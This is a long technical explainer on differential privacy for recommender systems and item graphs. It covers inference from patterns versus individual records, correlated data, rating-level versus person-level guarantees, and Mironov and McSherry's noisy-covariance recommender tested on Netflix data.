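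The same test works on a film graph. Suppose a streaming service has a million users, 4% of them gay, and its item graph contains a tight cluster of films. About 10,000 users have watched at least three films in the cluster. The graph has no labels for sexuality, so an observer needs another source, such as public profiles, to learn that 4,000 of these viewers are gay. Fay has never used the service, but she has praised three of the films on her blog. The observer puts the chance that she is gay at 40%, ten times the rate among all users. Removing any one viewer from the data changes this estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points, and adding Laplace noise to the count of 4,000 at ε = 1 typically changes it by a similar amount.

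Suppose instead that only five people had watched the films and two of them were gay. The estimate would again be 40%, but removing one of those two people would cut it to 25%. The noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4, nearly as large as the count of two. Differential privacy therefore obscures the pattern among five people but preserves the one among 10,000, and nobody has to decide in advance which patterns are sensitive. This also applies to clusters that correlate with age or politics.

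A single case can involve both kinds of inference. An observer would be applying a pattern if they guessed from the public Amazon reviews of "Mr. Smith" that he was gay, but using his record if they spotted his next purchase in the related-items lists.

### How well behaviour predicts private traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers, arranged as a table of users and liked pages, to train a statistical model to predict traits known from profiles and questionnaires. Given one person from each group, the model correctly distinguished gay from heterosexual men 88% of the time, Black from white Americans 95% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time. The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75. Fewer than 5% of the gay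 users had liked explicitly gay groups, so most predictions of sexual orientation relied on less obvious likes.

These percentages describe pairs of people, one from each group, so they overstate how reliably the model could pick out members of a small group. If 4% of men are gay and the model's scores follow normal curves, a threshold that includes half of the gay men also includes about 5% of other men, so only about 30% of the men above it are gay. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, point out that a person's recommendations reflect the same tastes as their likes, and that other people can sometimes see those recommendations.

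Kenny and colleagues used surnames, addresses and census statistics to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the ordinary 2010 data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that differential privacy may not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues, who include three of the four inventors of differential privacy, drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that the noise hid the respondents and left the patterns usable, as its designers intended.

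Because population inference is often this accurate, an attack's success rate means little without a comparison. The Census Bureau tested an attack on its own 2010 data that inferred race and ethnicity for 85% of people, and 75% of the inferences were correct. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* reports the same 75% for a much simpler method, which guessed that everyone belonged to the largest group in their census block. That method covered 98% of people and used data with differential privacy. The Bureau's attack may still have been harmful, because the simple guess is always wrong about people outside their block's largest group, and a correct inference reveals the most about them.

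### The argument for leaving patterns alone

The case for letting population inference through has four steps:

1. A privacy guarantee should limit what happens to people because somebody used their data.
2. Removing one person's record from a large dataset leaves a general pattern almost unchanged.
3. Anyone who applies the pattern to that person would therefore have reached almost the same conclusion without the record.
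4. A rule against such conclusions would forbid nearly every useful publication.

The second step fails for patterns that rest on a few people, but differential privacy obscures those patterns. The fourth step explains why Vadhan's bound does not use the observer's beliefs before the release as its baseline. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that comparing beliefs before and after the release would count even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation.

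The first step is a value judgement, and most of the disagreement is about it. McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, distinguishes data from a person from data about a person. People can withhold data that would come from them, but they often cannot control data about them, because other people's data or their own public behaviour may already reveal it. On this view, a guarantee about taking part in a computation can cover only data from the person. Anyone who thinks privacy means control over sensitive facts, whatever their source, will reject the first step.

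### If the person is harmed either way

If an insurer raises Fay's premium because of the films she likes, the harm to her is the same whether it used her record or a pattern. A wrong guess can also hurt her, as Calandrino and colleagues note about doubtful inferences of purchases.

The third step of the argument adds to the problem, because if Fay's record makes no difference to the pattern, refusing to share it gives her no protection. Only a large number of people could weaken the pattern by withdrawing, and they may have no reason to do so.

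Bun and colleagues reply that such predictions are not really about the individual, because the predicted ethnicity can change when someone moves across the country or changes their name, even though their actual ethnicity stays the same. This describes the method fairly but doesn't answer the complaint about harm. A correct prediction exposes a person regardless of how the predictor works, and most people will not move to avoid one.

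A better reply is that noise is the wrong remedy. In the film example, 4,000 of the 10,000 viewers are gay, while the average would suggest only 400. Hiding that difference of 3,600 people at ε = 1 requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 5,100, which is more than the count itself. That much noise would ruin the graph for recommending films. Rules against using predicted traits in insurance or hiring would leave the graph intact. A service could also avoid publishing clusters that correlate with a sensitive trait, or train its recommender so that traits are harder to infer, as Zhang and colleagues did for gender, age and occupation.

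The objection refutes the claim that differential privacy prevents harmful guesses about people, but not the narrower claim that joining the dataset adds little to the risk.

### Relatives and friends in the same data

The row-removal test works well only if removing a row also removes the information it contains from the dataset. When people in the dataset resemble or influence one another, other rows still contain some of that information.

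*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) gives the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both of their answers carry information about her. Changing only Ada's answer in the database would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. If Ada's genes had been different, Byron's answer might have been different too, and the factor could be as large as e^2ε. At ε = 1, an observer who starts at even odds about Ada's genes could become 88% certain instead of 73%. With five such relatives in the survey, the limit rises to over 99%.

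Researchers have long disagreed about whether differential privacy assumes that records are independent. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the dispute comes from confusing cause with association. Differential privacy limits the effect of one data point on the output, without assuming anything about where the data came from. How much the output reveals about Ada depends on the association between her data and the output, which the same ε limits only under a further condition, such as independent records or an observer who already knows every other row.

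Mittal's post *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* reports an attack that exploits such associations. The attack combined differentially private answers with friendships on Gowalla, a social network where people shared their locations, to infer where users had been. Mittal claims that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. McSherry replied in the comments that the original guarantee still holds and that its critics want a different one. Mittal had given the example of a close relative in a genetic database, and McSherry answered that whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution is an ethical question.

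Part of the leakage that Mittal's group measured was information the attacker already had. Changchang Liu, who worked on the attack, wrote in the same discussion that an attacker who knows the correlations has some information even at ε = 0. At that setting, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so none of that information can come from the output.

Still, if the correlations are strong enough, the output alone can come arbitrarily close to revealing a person's entry, as Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025) prove in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*. Their example is a database of yes-or-no entries in which, with some fixed probability, all the other entries match the first person's, and are random otherwise. The data holder publishes the share of "yes" entries with Laplace noise. If the first person's entry is "no"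 and all the others match it, the published share will be zero or below about half the time. In a large database, such a result is very unlikely in any other case, so an observer who sees it can be nearly certain that the first person's entry is "no".

The proof still works if a full match becomes less likely as the database grows, which Saeidian and colleagues describe as more realistic, but the revealing result then becomes rarer. For example, if a full match has a one-in-a-million chance and the first person's entry is "no" 10% of the time, the revealing result occurs about once in 20 million releases. The theorem concerns the worst possible output and does not show how much a typical release reveals.

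### No free lunch

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that no method can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arise. An item graph can illustrate the proof. A useful graph must distinguish a dataset in which 10,000 people watched both W and X from one in which 20,000 did. Changing one person's row hardly affects the noisy output, so we can choose a dataset of the first kind in which Ann has watched Z and one of the second kind in which she has not. Suppose these are the only two datasets that can occur, and they are equally likely. Before the release, an observer can only guess whether Ann has watched Z, but afterwards the link between W and X reveals the answer.

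No real population is like this, because 10,000 people's choices of film do not all vary with one other person's. However, a guarantee that holds for every possible population has to cover this case. Kifer and Machanavajjhala call a guarantee this strong free-lunch privacy. It applies the e^ε limit to every pair of datasets, not just neighbouring ones. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that free-lunch privacy limits the leakage about each entry, whatever the distribution of the data.

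A guarantee about correlated people that held for every possible population would require too much noise for the links to be useful. With a million users, a co-count can be anything from zero to a million, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise on a single link would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 million. A practical guarantee therefore has to rule out some populations as unrealistic.

### Definitions that allow for correlation

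The simplest way to allow for correlation is to treat related people as one unit. If each person has a guarantee of ε, a group of k people has one of kε, so protecting a family of five at ε = 1 means setting ε at 0.2 for each member. This works for small groups, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that the noise becomes unmanageable as groups grow. The method also assumes that a distant acquaintance's data reveals as much about a person as a spouse's does.

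Pufferfish, a framework that Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed after the no-free-lunch result, lets the data holder be more specific. The data holder first lists pairs of statements that an observer must not be able to tell apart, such as "Ann watched Z" and "Ann did not watch Z". The next step is to choose a set of probability distributions that might describe the data, including how people's choices depend on one another. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, give the condition for each pair of statements sᵢ and sⱼ, each distribution θ and each output ω:

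Pr[M(Data) = ω | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = ω | sⱼ, θ].

Pufferfish resembles differential privacy, but its probabilities cover the data as well as the noise. If Ann and her partner usually watch films together, assuming that Ann watched Z makes it likely that her partner did too, so the noise must hide the effects of both their records. If the chosen set contains exactly the distributions with independent records, Pufferfish becomes ordinary differential privacy. The protected statements can also concern a trait instead of a rating, so Pufferfish can limit some population inferences if the data holder knows how the trait relates to everything else.

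Inferential privacy limits how much an output can change an observer's relative belief in two possibilities. Xu and Zhao (2025), in *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier*, treat differential privacy as the case where this limit applies only to pairs of neighbouring datasets. They credit Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) with the version that applies it to every pair of possibilities. That version needs no assumptions about the data, but when the possibilities are whole datasets, it amounts to free-lunch privacy and sacrifices as much utility.

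The definitions that preserve more accuracy all depend on a model of the data. Mittal's group proposed dependent differential privacy, which adjusts the noise to a measure of how strongly each pair of records is related. It assumes that both the data holder and the attacker know this measure exactly. An overestimate only adds unnecessary noise, but an underestimate leaves people with less protection than the stated ε indicates. For example, a streaming service may not know that two of its users are a couple, while an attacker who knows them does.

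Pufferfish's protection can also fail when data is released repeatedly. Suppose the only declared secret is whether Ann watched Z. A program publishes two complete ratings matrices. In the left one she watched Z, and in the right one she did not. One matrix is real, and the program draws the other at random from the assumed distribution. After one run, nobody can tell which is real, so the program leaks nothing by Pufferfish's definition. If the program runs again and only one matrix changes, the other must be real, and the observer has everybody's data. Bai and colleagues concede that such examples are pathological, but the definition allows them.

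They also prove that Pufferfish losses can add up in the ordinary way, and the guarantees can hold after further processing, only if the methods also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy. They advise keeping existing differentially private methods and choosing a smaller ε. For example, suppose Ann's viewing strongly affects her partner's, but changes the probability of any pattern in everyone else's viewing by a factor of at most e^0.2. Hiding the couple's two rows contributes 2ε to the privacy loss, and the effect on everyone else adds 0.2. To keep the total at 1, the service must set ε at 0.4, which makes the Laplace noise 2.5 times as large as it would be at ε = 1. If the service treated Ann and 49 friends as a single unit, it would need 50 times as much noise.

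Correlation also complicates requests for deletion. *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation* (Massny, Bitar and colleagues, 2026) studies which other records a data holder must remove when someone asks it to delete one. One example is a chain of yes-or-no records in which the chance of a "yes" is 20% after a "yes" and 1% after a "no". Suppose the records show whether Cai watched a certain series each day, and he asks the service to forget Monday. Learning that he watched it on Tuesday multiplies the odds that he watched it on Monday by 20. Wednesday's "yes" alone would multiply those odds by 4, Thursday's by 1.6 and Friday's by 1.1.

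The service therefore has to remove some later records as well. If it removed only the days when Cai watched the series, each gap would reveal a "yes". The best method that Massny and colleagues found also removes some of the harmless "no" records at random, and keeps as many records as the chosen limit allows. It assumes that each day depends only on the day before, and that the data holder knows the probabilities.

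## What the guarantee hides: one rating or a whole person

The same ε can protect a single rating or everything a person has ever watched, depending on which datasets count as neighbours. In its draft guidelines, NIST (2023) gives the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose the stand publishes the total with Laplace noise at ε = 1. If neighbouring datasets differ in one sale, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so an observer who knows that the other customers bought 22 in total can tell that this customer bought about 610. The guarantee hides only whether the number was 610 or 611. If neighbouring datasets differ in everything one customer bought, and nobody can buy more than 700 a month, the standard deviation is about 990 and the published total reveals little about anyone. NIST considers this choice of unit more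 important, in many ways, than the choice of ε.

### Ratings, people, edges and nodes

Under rating-level privacy (also called event-level, item-level or record-level privacy), two ratings matrices are neighbours if they differ in one cell. Under person-level privacy, they are neighbours if they differ in one person's whole row. OpenDP's *The Local Model* distinguishes person-level from user-level privacy, since a user is usually but not always one person. If a family shares an account, a user-level guarantee hides everything the family watched on it. If one person has two accounts, a user-level guarantee of ε for each gives only a weaker guarantee of 2ε for both together.

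Researchers who work on graphs name their units after the parts of a graph. Edge-level privacy hides one link, and node-level privacy hides one point together with all its links. What this means for the people in the data depends on the graph:

| Graph | Hiding one edge | Hiding one node |
|---|---|---|
| User-item graph | Hides one rating | Hides one person's whole row, if the node is a user |
| Item graph | Hides a link between two films | Hides a film and its links |
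| User graph | Hides a link between two people | Hides a person's own links, but not their effect on other people's |

On the user-item graph, edge-level privacy is the same as rating-level privacy. *Common Neighborhood Estimation over Bipartite Graphs under Local Differential Privacy* (He, 2025) uses edge-level privacy in this sense to estimate how many neighbours two nodes share, which for two films is their co-count. Node-level privacy for users is the same as person-level privacy, as *Network change point localisation under local differential privacy* (2022) notes for a graph of Netflix viewing.

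An item graph has no people in it, so neither match holds there. A user graph has a node for each person, but deleting that node is different from deleting the person's row of the ratings matrix. In the five-person example with k = 1, Ann and Ben both link to Eve. Deleting Eve's node leaves them with no links. If Eve had never joined, Ann would have linked to Ben or Cai instead, and Ben would have linked to somebody else. A node-level guarantee does not cover these replacement links.

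Most published methods protect edges. *SoK: Practical Aspects of Releasing Differentially Private Graphs* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) lists 37 methods for releasing a whole graph, only five of which protect nodes. Mueller and colleagues found that papers on graph neural networks, which learn from a graph's links, often don't specify which unit the guarantee protects.

### The noise each unit requires

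Suppose nobody has more than c items. If a person who already has c − 1 items adds another, the new item forms a pair with each of the old ones, so c − 1 co-counts rise by one. If a new person joins with c items, every pair of those items gains one, which makes c(c − 1)/2 changes. These are the L1 sensitivities of the full list of co-counts. At ε = 1, and with δ = 10⁻⁵ for Gaussian noise by the common rule, every co-count needs noise with the following standard deviation:

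| Most items per person | Unit hidden | Co-counts changed | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One rating | 3 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | One person | 6 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| 200 | One rating | 199 | 281 | 68 |
| 200 | One person | 19,900 | 28,143 | 683 |

Hiding a whole person instead of one rating takes c/2 times as much Laplace noise, or √(c/2) times as much Gaussian noise. For c = 200, Laplace noise grows 100-fold and Gaussian noise tenfold. If two films have 10,000 viewers in common, rating-level Laplace noise would typically shift that co-count by about 3%, while person-level Laplace noise would typically shift it by nearly three times its value.

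Even two person-level guarantees with the same ε can differ. The table assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a row. *Smooth Anonymity for Sparse Graphs* (Esfandiari, Epasto and colleagues, 2022) instead defines them as differing by the replacement of one row with another. Replacing a row can remove 19,900 pairs and add 19,900 different ones, so the sensitivity doubles to 39,800.

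The gap between rating-level and person-level privacy is even wider when each cell of the ratings matrix gets its own noise. Esfandiari and colleagues consider a version of randomised response in which a program replaces each cell, with some probability, with a coin flip. At ε = 1, rating-level privacy requires the program to replace 54% of the cells. With a catalogue of 10,000 films, person-level privacy requires it to replace all but one cell in 20,000, which leaves an average of half a cell unreplaced in each person's row.

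### Hiding several ratings with a rating-level guarantee

A rating-level guarantee of ε weakens to kε for a group of k ratings, just as a person-level guarantee does for a family of k people, because removing the ratings one at a time can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε at each step. This property is called group privacy. A person with 200 ratings therefore gets only ε = 200 from a rating-level guarantee of ε = 1, which in principle allows an observer to become almost certain of anything about that person.

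For co-counts, the true privacy loss is smaller than kε. Group privacy counts every rating as if it changed c − 1 pairs, but a person's first film changes none, the second changes one, and so on. If the noise is set for rating-level privacy at ε = 1, the person-level ε is therefore 6/3 = 2 for somebody with four films and 19,900/199 = 100 for somebody with 200.

Even 100 is misleading, because it describes an output in which the noise on all 19,900 counts happens to be in the same direction. If we allow δ = 10⁻⁵, the advanced composition theorem gives a person-level ε of about 3.9. Rating-level noise on a large table of co-counts can therefore give heavy viewers some protection, but finding out how much requires a separate calculation.

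Hiding each record separately protects a person less when all their records affect the same number. Suppose a shop counts baskets instead of customers, and somebody buys the same medicine and test strips together every week. That person adds 52 to the year's count of baskets containing both items, and noise that is just large enough to hide one basket will not hide the weekly purchase. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (2021) describes a similar risk with medical data, where a guarantee that hides one blood pressure reading may still allow the release of an estimate of the patient's average.

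If δ is above zero, it grows too, and much faster than ε. Suppose ε = 1 and some output never occurs with a given dataset. After one change to the dataset, that output can occur with probability δ. After a second change, the probability can be e times that plus another δ, or about 3.7δ. After k changes, the total is δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this total is 1.3% for ten ratings and exceeds one for 15, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. *N2E* (2025), which adapts edge-level methods to protect nodes, states the group bound with only kδ, which is too low.

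Group privacy protects any k ratings, whoever they belong to. *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) points out that it is therefore more general than person-level privacy for people with k records each, which hides only records that belong to the same person. But people with more than k ratings get less protection. Mueller and colleagues mention the argument that this is acceptable because highly connected people shape a graph so much that analysts may have to expose them to measure it accurately. In an item graph, though, these people are often the most at risk. The targets in the 2011 experiments were mostly prolific reviewers, readers and listeners.

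One compromise is to choose the rating-level ε so that most people also receive a stated person-level guarantee. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a release that did this for 99% of users and gave the most active 1% less protection. It warns that adding inactive users weakens everyone's privacy. For example, suppose 99% of a service's users have at most 200 ratings, so the service sets the rating-level ε to 1/200 of the person-level target. If many dormant accounts join, the 99th percentile might fall to 150 ratings. The service would then raise the rating-level ε to 1/150 of the target and add less noise. A person with 200 ratings, whose guarantee previously met the target, would now have a person-level ε a third above it.

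### Capping, clipping and down-weighting

The easiest way to make person-level privacy practical is to use less of each person's data. A service can keep the first c items in each row, or a random c of them, and discard the rest. *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) adds the condition that the choice of which of a person's records to keep must depend only on that person's records. If a service kept each person's rarest films, for instance, one new viewer could make a film less rare and change what the service keeps from other people's rows.

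*User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) considers the extreme case in which each user keeps only one record, so rating-level and person-level privacy are the same. Keeping one record works for counting how many people watched each film, but it would remove every link from an item graph, because a link requires records of two films from the same person.

A higher cap introduces a bias against links that depend on heavy viewers. If someone has watched 200 films and the service keeps 20 at random, any given pair survives with probability (20 × 19)/(200 × 199), or just under 1%. Consider two pairs of films with 10,000 shared viewers each. The viewers of the first pair have watched at most 20 films each, and the viewers of the second have all watched 200. With person-level noise at ε = 1, the co-counts and noise would be:

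| Cap | Co-count, light viewers | Co-count, heavy viewers | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 28,143 | 683 |
| 20 | 10,000 | About 95 | 269 | 67 |

With Laplace noise, lowering the cap from 200 to 20 makes the first pair visible but doesn't help the second, whose expected count stays at about a third of the noise. With Gaussian noise, both pairs are clearly visible at a cap of 200, but lowering it to 20 almost hides the second. The right cap therefore depends on both the type of noise and how active people are.

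Multiplying heavy viewers' surviving pairs by about 105 would correct the bias on average. But a person with 200 films would then add about 105 to each of 190 pairs, which brings the sensitivity back to 19,900. Keeping each person's first 20 films instead of a random 20 fills the graph with what people watched when they joined and leaves out their later tastes.

Capping is harder on a friendship graph because each link counts towards two people's limits. Removing one person may bring a friend back under the cap, which changes the links the program keeps for others. Li and colleagues describe such methods as easy to implement but prone to high sensitivity and loss of information. A user-item graph avoids the high sensitivity because each link counts towards only one user's limit.

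Raskhodnikova and Smith (2015), in *Efficient Lipschitz Extensions for High-Dimensional Graph Statistics and Node Private Degree Distributions*, limit one person's effect without deleting links. They start with a statistic that one person can change only slightly when everyone is within the cap, then extend it to all other graphs while keeping each person's effect limited. The result is exact when everyone is within the cap and approximate otherwise. The cap can be far below the largest number of links any one person has, as long as few people exceed it by much. For a single number, such an extension always exists with no increase in sensitivity. The paper proves that this is not true in general for lists of numbers, and a table of co-counts is such a list.

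Clipping limits the size of a person's contribution instead of the number of items. A service could scale down each person's additions to the co-counts to a total of at most 190. Someone with 200 films would then add 0.0095 to each of 19,900 pairs. Random capping at 20 films gives the same result on average, but leaves to chance which pairs are counted. Both methods understate the links that come from heavy viewers. For the customer who bought the same two products 52 times, a limit of five baskets per pair would reduce the noise but make habitual purchases look occasional.

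Down-weighting reduces the influence of each record from an active person. If a person's pairs always have a total weight of one, the L1 sensitivity is one no matter how much they watch. Mironov and McSherry's recommender for the Netflix data also gave active users less weight. Li and colleagues describe wPINQ, a platform that applies the idea more generally. It scales down records that would otherwise require a lot of noise.

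Weighting also changes what the result measures, however. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a system that averages each user's values first and then averages the results. Suppose one person gives 100 films five stars and nine others each give one film two stars. The average rating is 4.75, but the average of the users' averages is 2.3. The paper reports no significant bias from this step in practical applications. In an item graph, the step favours links supported by people with short records, because each of their few pairs carries more weight.

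A service may also reset its cap every day or month. NIST warns that a daily limit protects what someone did on one day but not activities they repeat over many days. This can make reported values of ε hard to compare. Apple documents its guarantees per data collection event, and the blog "Ted is writing things" had to convert them into guarantees per user per day.

### Why hiding an edge does not hide a rating

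A company might build an item graph from exact ratings and add noise only to the finished links. This method could satisfy edge-level privacy with a small ε and still reveal individual ratings, because one rating can change many links.

A nearest-neighbour graph shows how. In the five-person example, let each film link to the one with the highest cosine similarity, and settle ties alphabetically. Ann then watches Z:

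| Film | Link before | Link after |
|---|---|---|
| W | X | X |
| X | W | Z |
| Y | Z | X |
| Z | Y | X |

Ann's one new rating removed three links and added three. Y's link changed even though she never watched Y, because Z now has a larger audience, which makes it less similar to Y.

The company now applies randomised response to the 12 possible links. With probability 73%, it reports truthfully whether a link exists, and otherwise it reports the opposite. The ratio of 73% to 27% is e, so the result satisfies edge-level privacy at ε = 1. An observer who knows every other rating wants to find out whether Ann watched Z. Six of the 12 reports depend on the answer, so together they can change the odds by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400. Starting from even odds, the observer could reach 99.8% certainty. An observer who goes with the majority of the six reports, and guesses when they tie,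 is right 88% of the time. If ε = 1 had applied to the rating, no method could have been right more than 73% of the time.

The gap widens with the size of the catalogue. Suppose there are 10,000 films, each with a list of its 50 nearest neighbours. When Z gains a viewer, its cosine similarity to every film with which it shares viewers can change. Z could enter or leave up to 9,999 other lists, and all 50 entries in its own list could be replaced. Each replacement removes one link and adds another, so up to 20,098 links could change. Fewer links change if films are ranked by raw co-counts, because only Z's pairs with Ann's other films are affected. If she has 199 others, at most 498 links change. By group privacy, hiding her rating at ε = 1 would still require an edge-level ε of about 0.002.

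*PrivGraph* (2023), a method for publishing graphs, recommends edge-level privacy for links that are independent of one another, such as email records. For links that people can deduce from one another, such as friendships, it suggests hiding k edges at once, which takes k times the privacy budget for results of the same quality. Choosing k for a friendship graph is a matter of judgement, but for a learned graph the company can calculate it from the rule that builds the links, since that rule determines how many links a single rating can change. The resulting k may be too large to be useful.

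Edge-level noise also hides a link between two popular films with 10,000 shared viewers just as thoroughly as the Y–Z link, which comes from Dee alone. Hiding the link between the popular films makes the recommendations worse without protecting anybody.

Adding the noise before building the graph avoids both problems. If the company picks each film's nearest neighbours from co-counts and audience sizes that already have rating-level or person-level noise, the guarantee holds however many links change. Training a neural network with an edge-level guarantee on a graph built from exact ratings doesn't give this protection, because its ε still applies to links rather than ratings or people.

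## Adding noise to the matrix of item similarities

In 2009, Mironov and McSherry built a recommender whose learning phase produces a noisy covariance for every pair of films. Most of that phase is designed to keep the effect of any one rating small enough for a modest amount of noise to hide.

### From star ratings to noisy covariances

The learning phase has six steps:

1. Add up all the ratings, count them, add noise to both totals and divide. This gives a noisy overall average.
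2. Do the same for each film, but include a number of fictitious ratings equal to the overall average.
3. Subtract each film's noisy average from its ratings. Then subtract each user's own average of what is left, again including some fictitious ratings at the overall average.
4. Clamp the results to a range from −B to B, so that anything above B becomes B and anything below −B becomes −B.
5. For each pair of films, take everyone who rated both, multiply each person's two centred ratings, scale the product by a weight for that person, and add up the results. Add up the weights separately. Then add noise to both totals.
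6. Divide the first total by the second, and clean up the resulting matrix.

The fictitious ratings in the second step keep the noise from producing absurd averages. Suppose a film has five ratings of five stars each, and the noise lowers the count from five to one. The plain average would be 25 stars. With 15 fictitious ratings of 3.6 stars added, it would be 4.9. For a film with 50,000 ratings, neither the noise nor the fictitious ratings noticeably change the average.

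The user averages in the third step need no noise because nobody outside the computation sees them. Centring the ratings on these averages removes the effect of some people's tendency to rate everything high, which would otherwise make every pair of films look related. It also makes the numbers smaller, so the clamp distorts fewer of them.

The weight in the fifth step is the inverse of the norm of the user's rating indicator, a row with a 1 for each film the user has rated and a 0 for every other film. For a user with c ratings, the norm is √c, so the weight is 1/√c. A user with four ratings has a weight of 1/2, and a user with 100 has a weight of 1/10. Active users still contribute more in total because they have more pairs, but much less than they would without the weights.

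The sixth step uses only noisy totals, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Dividing by a small, noisy weight can produce extreme values for pairs of rarely rated films. Mironov and McSherry therefore use shrinkage, which pulls each pair's value towards the average of the whole matrix, just as the fictitious ratings pull a film towards the overall average. Shrinkage hardly affects pairs that many people have rated. Mironov and McSherry then replace the matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps only its few strongest patterns. Dropping the weak patterns removes more noise than information, because tastes tend to follow a small number of patterns, such as a liking for action films, while random noise spreads over thousands of unrelated directions.

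### How far one rating can move the matrix

Suppose Ann has c ratings and adds one more. Let r be her row of centred and clamped ratings before the change and r′ the row afterwards, with zeros for films she has not rated. Her weight falls from w = 1/√c to w′ = 1/√(c + 1). Her contribution to the matrix is w·rrᵀ before and w′·r′r′ᵀ after, where rrᵀ is the table of products of every two entries in r. The difference splits into three parts:

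w′r′r′ᵀ − w·rrᵀ = w′r′(r′ − r)ᵀ + w(r′ − r)rᵀ + (w′ − w)r′rᵀ.

We measure the size of a row or matrix by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of a table of products is the product of the two rows' norms. No entry of r exceeds B, so the norm of r is at most B√c, and multiplying r by w reduces this bound to B. The same holds for r′ and w′. The norm of each of the first two parts is therefore at most B times the norm of r′ − r.

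The third part comes from the change in Ann's weight. Its norm is at most (1/√c − 1/√(c + 1)) × B²√c√(c + 1), which simplifies to B²(√(c + 1) − √c) and is never more than B².

The last step is to bound r′ − r. The new rating adds an entry of size at most B and changes Ann's average, which shifts her c other centred ratings. Let β be the number of fictitious ratings in her average and α the largest possible gap between the new rating and that average. The average moves by at most α/(c + 1 + β), and clamping cannot make the shifts larger. The squares of the c shifts therefore add up to less than cα²/(c + β)², which is largest when c = β, where it equals α²/(4β). The squared norm of r′ − r is thus at most B² + α²/(4β).

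The final bound requires β to be at least α²/(4B²). The squared norm is then at most 2B², so the norm is at most √2·B. The whole change is therefore at most 2 × B × √2·B + B² = (1 + 2√2)B², or about 3.83B². If stars run from 1 to 5 and the film averages stay in that range, α is at most 8, so with B = 1 each user needs at least 16 fictitious ratings.

The same argument gives a limit of 3 for the matrix of weights. Neither limit depends on the number of users or films, or on how many ratings Ann has. Without the weights, a rating from someone who had already rated the other 17,769 films in Netflix's data could change the covariance matrix by about 190B², even ignoring the shift in that person's average. The noise would then have to be about 50 times as large for everyone.

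### Why the item matrix is the best place for the noise

The limit on one rating's effect does not depend on the number of users, so the noise in the item matrix can stay the same while the totals grow. Adding noise instead to every cell of the ratings matrix, or to a matrix of similarities between users, does far more damage.

Simple counts make the comparison easy. Suppose a service has 480,000 users and 17,770 films, nobody has watched more than 200 films, and the guarantee hides one viewing at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with Gaussian noise by the common rule. The standard deviation of the noise in each count would be:

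| Where the noise goes | Numbers that receive noise | Noise in each count | With four times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-counts of films | 158 million | 68 | 68 |
| Cells of the ratings matrix, before counting | 8.5 billion | About 16,300 | About 32,500 |
| Numbers of films that two users share | 115 billion | About 3,400 | About 6,700 |

If two films have 10,000 viewers in common, noise added to the co-counts changes that number by less than 1%. Noise added to the cells would produce an error larger than the count itself. Each cell needs noise with a standard deviation of only 4.8, but a co-count computed from the noisy cells includes a product of two noise terms for every user, even those who watched neither film. These products partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of users, while the true co-count grows in direct proportion to that number. More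 users therefore reduce the relative error, but slowly. With four times as many users and 40,000 common viewers, the noise would still be about 80% of the count.

In the user-user matrix, the noise gets larger relative to the counts as more users join. If everyone else has watched a film, one new viewing of it changes the number of films that the viewer shares with each of 479,999 people. The noise has to hide all those changes, so it grows with the square root of the number of users. The counts don't grow, because new users don't change how many films two existing users have in common. Under the limit in this example, no pair can share more than 200 films, and the noise is about 17 times that maximum.

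### The Netflix test

Mironov and McSherry tested their method on the Netflix competition data, which has about 100 million ratings by 480,000 users of 17,770 films. They fed the noisy covariances into two kinds of recommender. One predicted a rating from the user's ratings of the most similar films, and the other used singular value decomposition (SVD), which describes films and users by a few underlying dimensions of taste. They compared both with Cinematch, Netflix's own system at the time, using the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's RMSE was about 0.95 stars.

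The parameter θ sets the total noise. Each measurement receives a share of θ, and its noise has a standard deviation equal to its sensitivity divided by that share. At θ = 0.15, both private methods matched Cinematch, and with less noise they did better. However, Cinematch was a modest target, since a team won Netflix's prize for beating it by 10% that same year. The test therefore shows that a private recommender could be as good as a working commercial one, but not that privacy can be added without losing accuracy.

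Multiplying θ by √(2 ln(2/δ)) gives ε. If each measurement has a δ of one in a million, the factor is 5.39, so θ = 0.15 corresponds to an ε of about 0.8. If we ignore δ, an observer who starts out 50% sure that Ann rated a certain film can become at most 69% sure after a single release of the matrix. Calandrino and colleagues tried to uncover this kind of secret in their 2011 experiments.

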